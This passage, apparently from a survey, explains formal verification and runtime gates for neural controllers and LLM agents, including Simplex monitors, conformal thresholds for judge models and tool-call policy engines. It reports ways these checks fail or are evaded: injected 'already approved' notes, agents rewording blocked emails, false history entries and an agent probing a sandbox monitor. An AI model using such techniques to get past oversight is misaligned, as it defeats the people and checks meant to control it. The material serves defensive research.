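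A better method replaces each term with a straight line that is never below it. Over this range, the lines (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2 work. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1, which proves the rule. For larger networks, even this method gives somewhat loose bounds, so verifiers also split the problem. They might treat negative and positive x separately, bound each case, and keep splitting until they have proved every case or found an input that breaks the rule. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading verifier that does this for many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

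The size of network that can be verified depends heavily on the property being proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes benchmarks that include ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For an image classifier, the property is typically that its answer stays the same when one particular image changes slightly. A proof of that covers a tiny part of what a camera might see, so VGG-16's inclusion is little evidence that anyone could verify a complete driving system.

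Verifying a controller together with the vehicle it steers is harder, because each output changes the next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the next state of such a system as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (F(xₜ) + B·u(xₜ) + ε)δ

Here xₜ is the current state, F describes how the vehicle moves without control input, u is the network's output, B translates that output into motion, ε is a disturbance such as wind, and δ is the length of a time step. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The system is safe if every path reaches the goal and no set overlaps a forbidden region.

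Small losses of precision grow quickly in this process. Suppose a controller halves the car's distance from the lane center at every step. From 1 meter away, the car is within a millimeter of the center after ten steps. A verifier that bounds the position and the correction separately ignores that the correction always points toward the center, so it calculates that the car could be 1.5 meters away after one step and almost 58 meters away after ten. These bounds are valid but too loose to be useful. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often suffered from errors of this kind. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that more precise methods scale poorly.

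Akinwande and colleagues model the network and the vehicle's motion in one calculation, which preserves the connection between position and correction from step to step. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but say the best existing solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and vehicle dynamics that autonomous systems need.

When such a proof exists, certifying a single action takes little computation. If the proof covers every starting state within 1 meter of the lane center, a program only has to check that the car is within that range, allowing for sensor error. If the sensor can be off by 10 centimeters, the measured distance must be 90 centimeters or less.

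### What each proof takes on trust

Every guarantee has a trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for it to hold.

| Method | What the proof covers | Trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | Every run of one program from an allowed starting state | The policy, the procedure that computes the formula, the proof checker, whatever sets up the starting state, and the processor |
| Lean action certificate | One action on a recorded state | Lean's kernel, the conditions, the executor, and the record of the state |
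| Workflow proof | The fit between the steps of a plan | Lean's kernel, the conditions written for each step, and the language model's ability to carry out each step |
| Controller verification | Every input in a set, or every path from a set of starting states | The verifier, the equations of motion, the limits on disturbances, the sensors, and the computer that runs the network |

The checking software in the first three rows is small. Neural network verifiers are much larger programs, and because they can be wrong, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which one is wrong. If every tool wrongly reports that a rule holds, the scoring cannot detect the mistake.

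Even inside the computer, a verifier's model of a network can differ from the network itself, because many verifiers assume exact real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. Ladner and colleagues explain that for inputs very close to a limit, the verdict can depend on the software that runs the network. For 2026 the organizers fixed the software versions and stopped accepting inputs that fell slightly outside the permitted set. This makes the results repeatable, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict on another machine. An engineer can reduce the risk by proving a stricter limit than the one the vehicle needs.

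### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building advanced AI systems around proofs of this general kind. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

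A lane change shows how the components fit together. A car plans to move into the next lane, 20 meters ahead of another car traveling at the same speed. The maneuver takes four seconds. The specification requires a gap of at least 2 meters throughout, and the world model assumes that the other driver accelerates by at most 2 meters per second squared. In four seconds the other car can then gain at most

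½ × 2 × 4² = 16 meters

This leaves a gap of 4 meters, so the verifier approves the maneuver. If the other driver instead accelerates at 3 meters per second squared, their car gains 24 meters and the two collide. The proof is still valid because it assumed the driver would stay within the lower limit.

Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and a model of the world is at best an approximation. This gap is central to Dickson's (2024) objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve processes too complex to model well, and that measuring the starting conditions would be difficult even with a good model. Better automated provers would not remove these difficulties, because they affect the premises of the proof.

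Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a related "symbolic–physical gap". A vehicle turns sensor readings into symbols such as "car, 20 meters behind", reasons about the symbols, and turns the decision back into movement. Information can disappear at each stage. If the other car is actually 15 meters behind, the proof fails even if the driver is perfectly predictable. They also find that applying formal verification directly to large AI models raises severe problems of scale and specification.

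Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model can be deliberately pessimistic instead of exact. Assuming an acceleration of 3 instead of 2 would make the car wait for a gap of 26 meters, and allowing for a 5-meter sensor error would raise that to 31. The car would then change lanes less often, and in heavy traffic perhaps never. The guarantee can also be a probability, which Dalrymple and colleagues expressly allow. If 99.9 percent of drivers stay below the assumed limit, the proof supports a 99.9 percent guarantee for this maneuver, provided that the other assumptions hold and the drivers the car meets resemble those in the data.

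Zheng and colleagues propose a narrower approach that would keep explicit world models but treat them as fallible, and direct the proofs at smaller components and the connections between them. A vision system would need specified conditions under which its output is reliable, and would have to return "unknown" when they don't hold. A monitor could then switch control to a simpler, verified controller. This approach doesn't prove the large model itself correct, but current verifiers can handle the proofs it requires.

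The replies work best where engineers know which quantities matter and can measure how far each one varies, as with braking distances and payment totals. A pessimistic limit on acceleration doesn't help if the world model leaves out a motorcycle. For an AI system that advises millions of people, nobody has a list of the relevant quantities, let alone limits on them. Even for the lane change, the figure of 3 meters per second squared has to come from observing drivers rather than from a proof.

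## Which rules a runtime gate can enforce

A runtime gate checks the exact action the system proposes, but it has to allow or block the action before it takes effect, using only information about what has happened so far. This limits the rules it can enforce, however good its software is.

### Rules against bad events and rules that require good ones

The $500 daily cap is a safety property, while "every payment is eventually confirmed" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually. The general definitions are:

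- **Safety:** every trace that breaks the rule has a finite beginning after which every continuation also breaks it.
- **Liveness:** every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

Many ordinary rules combine a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. For example, "Pay each invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment (safety) and requires a first one (liveness).

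Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor observes a single run and cannot predict later steps. The program might also end at any time, so the monitor cannot allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. Schneider proved from these facts that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In one of his examples, an online sale, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot guarantee the service because the seller can stop.

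A runtime gate also cannot enforce some safety properties. One is the rule that every permitted transfer must go out within an hour of the user's request, because time keeps passing after the gate stops the assistant. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. If the limit counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program. A gate that can only block transfers can report a missed one-hour deadline but cannot prevent it.

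### Why irreversible actions narrow the choice

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyzes edit automata, which can hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. To enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", an edit automaton holds the payment, lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through, and releases it only when the confirmation arrives, so an unconfirmed payment is never made.

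This works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate the action. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then suppress the email. Overlapping actions are also a problem. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the assistant always starts another payment before the last one is confirmed. At least one payment is then always unconfirmed, so an edit automaton that must preserve the order of actions would hold back every payment forever, even if every confirmation eventually came.

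Ray considers gates for agents whose actions are irreversible, so the gate must decide on each action immediately. It must never let a violation through, and it must never change a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. No gate can meet both requirements for the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If the gate blocks the first payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and the payment can't be undone. Substituting a different action changes a run that may have obeyed the rule, and substituting an equivalent payment doesn't help because that payment may never be confirmed either.

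Ray's main theorem assumes that the gate has an error-free test for every term in the rule. Such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's program can tell whether any trace so far contains a violation. The daily cap and the revocation rule meet both conditions. The theorem covers every rule except those that no behavior could satisfy.

Designers can sometimes replace a liveness rule with an enforceable safety rule that serves the same purpose, such as "No payment goes out before its confirmation." This rule works if the user gives the confirmation, but not if the confirmation is a receipt that the payee sends after being paid.

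Agents often omit required steps. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines runs in which coding agents on a security benchmark wrote code that passed the functional tests. With the model GLM-5.3, 57 percent of these runs omitted a necessary safety step, while 30 percent included a forbidden action. A language model labeled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In one run with another model, the agent added a "remember me" option to a login page but no check to reject expired sessions. On a separate set of runs that human experts had checked, the best of 14 existing models found only 49 percent of the omitted steps.

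Checking the whole plan beforehand can enforce some of these duties. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a program verifies it before any tool runs. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier checks that every route to successful completion includes that step. The system also checks for unfinished duties when the task ends, but an agent that crashes halfway can still leave the file unchecked.

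### Rule sets that no program can fully analyze

A mistake in a rule set can leave it unable to block anything, which a gate's owner would want to know before deploying it. Ray proves that no program can determine for every rule set whether it forbids anything if the rule language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Ray constructs a rule that is broken exactly when the simulated program halts, so deciding whether anything could break the rule would mean solving the halting problem. A gate could still enforce the rule one step at a time, without predicting whether it would ever need to block.

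A more restricted language avoids this problem. Its counters only go up, each is compared only with fixed numbers, and each recipient has a separate total. Under the $500 cap, every total above $500 has the same consequence, so an analyzer working in whole dollars needs only the values from 0 to 500 and one for "over 500". It also needs to examine only one recipient, because the rule treats them all alike. Ray shows that analysis in this language is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though the analysis could still take a very long time. The language can express spending caps, revocation and "log in before reading", but not "total refunds may never exceed total receipts", because that rule compares two running totals.

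### When the gate depends on a judge

These results assume exact tests, but the assistant's rule about personal data depends on a judge. The judge typically gives each email a risk score, and the gate blocks scores at or above a threshold. The gate can miss a violation or block a correct action. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. The judge misses 2 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct actions. The expected results are:

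| | Violations | Correct actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Allowed | 0.2 | 9,490.5 |
| Blocked | 9.8 | 499.5 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

The gate blocks about 500 correct actions to stop about 10 violations, so only about 2 percent of its blocks are justified. It misses 0.2 violations on average, and if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

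Now suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-block rate to 1 percent but raises the miss rate to 20 percent. The gate then blocks about 100 correct actions and misses 2 violations. That is about 400 fewer false blocks and 1.8 more missed violations, so the higher threshold is better only if a missed violation does less harm than about 222 false blocks. That might be true of a messy calendar entry but not of a leaked medical file.

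The information available to a gate sets the lowest false-block rate it can achieve at each miss rate. Ray derives this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The best method is to block the actions whose evidence is most typical of violations relative to correct actions. Adding software that uses the same evidence cannot beat this limit, but better evidence sometimes can if the judge is able to use it. Ray tested this with pairs of cases that had identical tool calls and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user, who had authority, or from untrusted text returned by a tool. A judge given only the call would score 50 percent. When also given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 97 percent, but one with 3 billion scored only 56 percent.

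### What a conformal certificate promises

A judge's true miss rate is unknown, but a gate's owner can bound it using examples. The method is conformal risk control, and the resulting guarantee is a conformal certificate. In Ray's version, the owner chooses a maximum miss rate α, collects n actions known to be violations, and has the judge score them. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

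k = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If k is 0, the gate blocks everything.

With 99 known violations and a 5 percent target, k is 5. Suppose the next violation is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Then, ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The gate misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest known violation, which has a probability of 5 in 100. This argument works for any judge, but a bad judge requires a lower threshold, which means more false blocks.

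With few examples, the certificate can become useless. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, gives the general condition. For a gate, it becomes

(misses among the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next violation will be a miss. With 15 examples and no misses, the left side is 1/16, or 6.25 percent, which is above a 5 percent target. Meeting that target requires at least 19 examples. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) assumes that the most cautious setting always meets the target, which makes the method work even with too few examples. For a gate, that setting blocks every action, so the certificate is valid but the agent can do nothing.

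Ray ran into this problem with 23 judges and 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Only 35 of the instructions were violations, and each calibration used half of those. At a 5 percent target, every judge's threshold blocked everything. At 10 percent, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of legitimate instructions. The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so these figures do not predict how the judges would perform in a working agent.

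Longer tasks require more known violations for calibration. If each run has up to ten steps and the owner wants at most a 5 percent chance of any violation getting through, Ray's method divides the target by ten, to 0.5 percent per step, which requires at least 199 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but the calibration runs must then be exchangeable with those in deployment.

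*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is also an average over both the calibration examples and the new case, so a threshold from an unlucky set of examples can miss a larger share of violations than the target. The guarantee applies to the proportion of violations that the gate misses, not the chance that a particular approved email is a violation. In the example of 10,000 actions, 99.998 percent of the allowed actions are correct, but 99.9 percent of all the actions were correct before the gate checked them.

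An attacker can break the assumption that new violations resemble the old ones. Ray added a short note to each violation claiming that an administrator had already approved it. At a fixed threshold, miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges and did not clearly change for the other three. Suppose the original limit for a whole run of H steps is δ, and an attacker can add at most η to the miss rate at any step. The new limit is then δ + Hη. The owner can compensate with a stricter target if η is known and small enough, but testing particular attacks does not establish η, because an untested one might work better. This attack does not affect the cap or the revocation rule, because checking them does not involve the judge.

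### How blocking changes later behavior

The example of 10,000 actions treats them as a fixed list, but an agent can react when the gate blocks one. Suppose that it rewrites each blocked email and tries up to five times in all. If the judge misses 2 percent of attempts independently, the chance that a violation eventually gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

About one of the ten violations then succeeds, five times as many as before. Real attempts are not independent, so the number could be lower if the judge recognizes every version of the email, or higher if the agent finds wording that works reliably.

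Ray proves that logs made without the gate may not be enough to predict how an agent will respond to being blocked. Two agents can produce identical logs when nothing blocks them, but when a gate blocks their first action, one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation. No analysis of those logs and the judge's scores can correctly predict how often the gate would have to intervene for both agents.

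Ray also ran 389 attack scenarios with and without a gate. With the stricter of two gates, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the more lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray interprets the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next. Some could also be due to chance, because the model server did not always give the same results for repeated runs.

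Blocking a legitimate action can keep an agent from completing the rest of its task. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guard blocked nine legitimate actions, and the agent failed to reach the authorized result in all nine cases. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports a loss of usefulness in 55 of 300 coding runs and identifies the main remaining problem as agents giving up on feasible work after a guardrail intervenes.

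The content of a gate's refusal message also affects how the agent behaves. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that identified the broken rule and gave a hint. Across five models, adding the rule and hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and increased successful corrections from 34 to 48. Evaluating a gate therefore requires running the agent with that gate and its actual messages in place.

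### Permitted actions that break a rule together

Checking each action separately can fail even when every check is correct. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted, but the user had also limited the total. An agent based on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose made little difference, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the total prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the harmless control runs. This is the same remedy as the running total for the daily cap, and it works because a single run contains all the information the guard needs.

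Some rules depend on more than one run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but the reasons the user is busy must not influence which times it offers. The user is busy at 9 and free at 10 and 11. If the 9 o'clock appointment is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers 10. If it is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers 11. Each offer is truthful and permitted on its own. The problem appears only when we compare the two runs, because the user's free times are the same in both and the offer changes with the private reason.

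A guard that sees only one run cannot detect this violation without also flagging some compliant runs. An assistant that ignored the reason could have offered 10 every time, and another could have offered 11 every time. Each run on its own is therefore consistent with the rule, and a guard that never flags a compliant run must allow both. Schneider had already noted that rules about information flow have this property, because whether information leaks depends partly on what would have happened in other runs.

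Pandey and colleagues showed runs like these to nine language models, with 30 trials for each. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking pair, and the ninth blocked something in 3 trials, about as rarely as it blocked harmless runs. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

Comparing two runs is still inconclusive if the assistant sometimes chooses at random, because it might have offered different times without using the private reason. An auditor needs many runs with each reason to see whether the pattern of offers changes. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way and found no leak in 80 runs. They had reported a leak in their first analysis, but only because they counted a word that happened to be phrased differently in the two conditions. The times offered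 were identical.

Designers can also prevent the leak by giving the part of the assistant that writes the offer only the list of free times. The reason for an appointment then cannot affect the offer, but the assistant also cannot use it to leave the user extra time after the interview.

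## Runtime gates in vehicles, aircraft and software agents

When a gate blocks a payment, the money stays where it is, but a car traveling at 20 meters per second keeps moving after a gate blocks a steering command. A gate in a vehicle therefore needs a safe command to send in place of the one it rejects.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture provides such a command. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to machines controlled by neural networks. It has three components:

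- a high-performance controller, here a neural network, which normally runs the machine and which nobody has verified
- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to analyze and may do no more than brake to a stop
- a monitor, which selects the controller whose commands reach the motors and brakes

The design depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. A typical cycle works as follows:

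1. The sensors measure the current state, such as position and speed.
2. The neural network proposes a command.
3. The monitor checks whether the machine will still be in the recoverable region at the next check if the network stays in control until then.
4. If it will, the network's command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over.
5. After a takeover, the monitor returns control to the network once the machine is well inside the region again.

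Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 meters per second, and the fallback can brake at 5 meters per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters. Switching at exactly 40 meters could be too late, because the monitor might check only every tenth of a second and the network might accelerate in the meantime. Let v be the speed, τ the time between checks, a the greatest possible acceleration and b the braking rate. The network may stay in control only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

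vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

This adds the distance the car could cover before the next check to the stopping distance from the speed it could have reached by then. If a is 3 meters per second squared, the total is about 43.2 meters.

If the monitor returned control as soon as this condition held again, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Nesti and colleagues warn that careless alternation can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to require an extra margin, such as 10 meters, before switching back.

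An airplane can't stop in midair, so its fallback might level the wings and climb. The monitor would have to switch to the fallback while the plane still had enough height to pull up. Zheng and colleagues propose switching to a simpler controller in both drones and cars, which is also a Simplex design.

Finding the recoverable region is the hard part. For an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps balancing it, Nesti and colleagues used a standard mathematical method to find a set of states from which the fallback always restores balance, though the set may omit some recoverable states. Their other machine was a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Equations that cover every danger a rover might meet are difficult to write, so they used a safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. These limits are easier to set, but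 there is no proof that the fallback can recover from every state within them.

### What the guarantee covers

The machine starts in the recoverable region. The monitor lets the network act only when the machine will remain there, and otherwise the fallback keeps it there. The machine therefore never leaves the region. This safety argument does not depend on how the network works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

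The proof certifies that the machine stays within a stated set of safe states. Its trusted base includes the sensors, the equations of motion, the monitor, the fallback and the hardware they run on. The learned controller remains uncertified. A car can satisfy the guarantee and still take the wrong exit or stop every hundred meters for no reason.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured this gap in a simulator. They inserted faulty commands that made a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its fuel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44 percent of the time, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised the rate to 73 percent. The first monitor's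 failure was expected, because the researchers chose faults that a driving-safety monitor cannot detect. The second monitor's result is more informative because it shows that a gate can protect a goal if the specification includes that goal.

### Synergistic Simplex

A fallback that brakes too readily makes a car safe but not very useful. Perception Simplex, an earlier design, backs up a learned obstacle detector with a simple algorithm that processes laser scans. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 meters, for example, it detects anything at least 70 centimeters tall at 50 meters. This limit determines how fast the car can safely drive. If the learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle, the car makes a full stop. But the algorithm has no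 lane information, so the car may also stop for something in the next lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the learned system and the safety layer exchange information. When the safety layer finds a proposed action unsafe, it sends the learned system the constraint that the action would violate, such as the position of an obstacle, and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise the fallback takes over. The proof consists only of showing that every possible outcome is either an action that has passed the check or the fallback's own safe action.

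More controversially, the safety layer in turn uses the learned system's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues note that certification standards for cars and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable learned information. They prove that using lane information doesn't weaken the original guarantee if the lane and obstacle detectors don't depend on each other's output. A failure of the obstacle detector alone still can't cause an unsafe action. The safety layer may not use output from an earlier step that feeds the obstacle detector, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

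If the lane and obstacle detectors fail together, neither design guarantees safety, and the new one is somewhat riskier. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action when both detectors fail | If f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
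|---|---|---:|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 70% |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 90% |

In simulation, the researchers made the learned system miss an obstacle in the car's lane. Without a safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs, but both Simplex designs always stopped the car in time. When the obstacle was in a neighboring lane, the car completed its route in one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and in seven of ten with the design that uses lane information. In a separate simulator, a planner that received the safety layer's constraints completed the route in 29 of 39 runs.

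The tests are small, and the proof assumes working sensors and obstacles that don't move toward the car. It also treats two detectors as independent if neither uses the other's output, even when both process the same camera images and fog could make both fail at once. Bansal and colleagues correctly reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous even without the link, but the table shows that the link adds to the danger.

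### Rule engines for tool calls

A software agent can usually stop safely, so its gate rarely needs a fallback controller. The difficulty is working out what a proposed action would do. This is easiest when the agent calls tools with explicit arguments, such as a recipient and an amount. AgentSpec and Progent, two rule engines for agents, check such calls against written rules. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes both as stateless, like Cedar, meaning they judge each call without tracking where data has gone.

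In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a rule engine that tracks earlier events only if a tool result or a message from the user confirms them. The agent's own claims don't count as confirmation. A language model translates a company's written policy into rules before the agent starts work, and an ordinary program enforces them in microseconds.

Many of the model's rules were unusable. For example, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop for faults like this. To find rules that worked but were too strict, the researchers replayed recorded runs made without the gate. One rule from an earlier test would have refused 96 percent of the relevant calls in runs that had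 completed their tasks.

On customer-service tasks for the airline, the finished gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The agent also made fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353. On banking tasks with attacks, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account because it allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or previously dealt with. The same rule blocked a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. Without attacks, the agent completed 71 percent of the banking tasks with the gate and 79 percent without it.

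### Running a command before allowing it

Coding agents often work through a command line, where the text of a command may not show its effects. A command that runs a script can read, change or send any file that the script has access to. Tether finds out what a command does by running it in a disposable sandbox:

1. The command runs in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so its changes don't reach the real files. A proxy holds any outgoing network request.
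2. Tether records the program's requests to the operating system and infers a list of simpler actions from them, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file".
3. A policy engine checks the actions against its rules and against labels that show how sensitive each file is.
4. If the policy permits everything, Tether commits the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company has a sensitive inventory of its servers and a harmless status report. The policy permits uploading only public files.

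| Step | Command | Label on the report beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed, and the report's label becomes Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Denied |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a stateless rule engine would have to treat them alike. Tether can distinguish them because the label stays with the data through any number of copies. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, keeps track of earlier tool calls, but Sistla and colleagues explain that it can follow data through only a fixed number of steps.

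Tether cannot observe what happens inside a running program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a leak but sometimes blocks harmless work. For example, a search through every file on a computer also opens the secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

The policy language is built into Lean, so the researchers could prove properties of the policy itself. They proved that their 24-rule policy maintains seven invariants for sequences of actions of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. The proofs apply to the inferred actions, so they depend on the inference being complete. To test this, the researchers had an AI agent try to get around Tether. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version. After the researchers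 fixed gaps in the tracing, it never succeeded against the third version.

### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks to compare Tether with Auto Mode, the judge that screens commands in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In this comparison, Auto Mode used the model Claude Sonnet 5.

| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
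|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 86.9% | 35.3% | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 82.4% | 14.7% | 98.6% | 1.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 attacks. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, but 50 of these involved protected-file edits that the task had not called for, and some users would want those blocked. On LinuxArena, the judge with Tether's policy disrupted harmless work less than Tether did and missed only two of 145 attacks, so Tether's advantage in catching attacks there is small.

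These figures cover only runs that are "in scope", which means that Tether could trace and model every action. The researchers left out three kinds of run:

- runs that they could not replay faithfully, for instance because they depended on an outside service that the team could not imitate
- runs that used databases or left programs working in the background, which Tether can block altogether but cannot yet follow in detail
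- runs whose harm lies in the meaning of a change, such as a damaging edit to a file that the agent was allowed to edit

Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1 percent on LinuxArena require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make. A formal monitor could therefore catch every remaining attack and still miss many attacks overall. The team also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark traces, so it might do less well on unfamiliar tasks. Because the runs were recordings, no agent could change its plan after a block.

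The sandbox helps most when an action's effects are easy to discard. Tether can discard a changed file, but it cannot recall a network request once the proxy has forwarded it. Few systems can repair such effects. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 38 agent products and frameworks, of which 37 offered sandboxing and 37 offered human approval. Only two showed any ability to reverse effects outside the agent, and both only cleaned up after their own failed setup steps.

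### Formal monitoring of recorded traces

A monitor needs a record of the events its rules mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how often existing benchmarks provide one. They fed recorded runs into MonPoly, an established program for checking temporal logic, and used five general rules. Each rule required prior approval for one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rule for deletions has the form

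G(delete(x) → O approved(x))

where O means "at some earlier point".

The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8 percent of the attacks in STAC, another collection. They also flagged 29.3 percent of AgentDojo's harmless runs (95 percent interval 22 to 38 percent). In the banking tasks, where legitimate work is mostly payments, they flagged 79 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that this many false alarms might be acceptable for choosing runs for a person to review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

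Much of the imprecision comes from the recordings. An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the condition "approved" is never true. The rule therefore flags every payment and deletion, as a simple keyword list would. But in recordings from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 52.5 percent of runs included the user's permission before the agent changed anything.

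A narrower rule flagged a payment only if its recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. In the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 percent of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79 to 70 percent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

False entries in an agent's history can also mislead a monitor. When the researchers added a false account entry to the text the agent had read, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. This error disappeared when the monitor counted only entries returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, with no change in detection or false alarms. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still deceive the monitor.

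A gate that uses such rules must also detect violations in time to block the harmful call. In 52 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful call, and in another 18 percent, at that call. In the remaining 30 percent, the monitor never raised an alarm.

### The verifier tax

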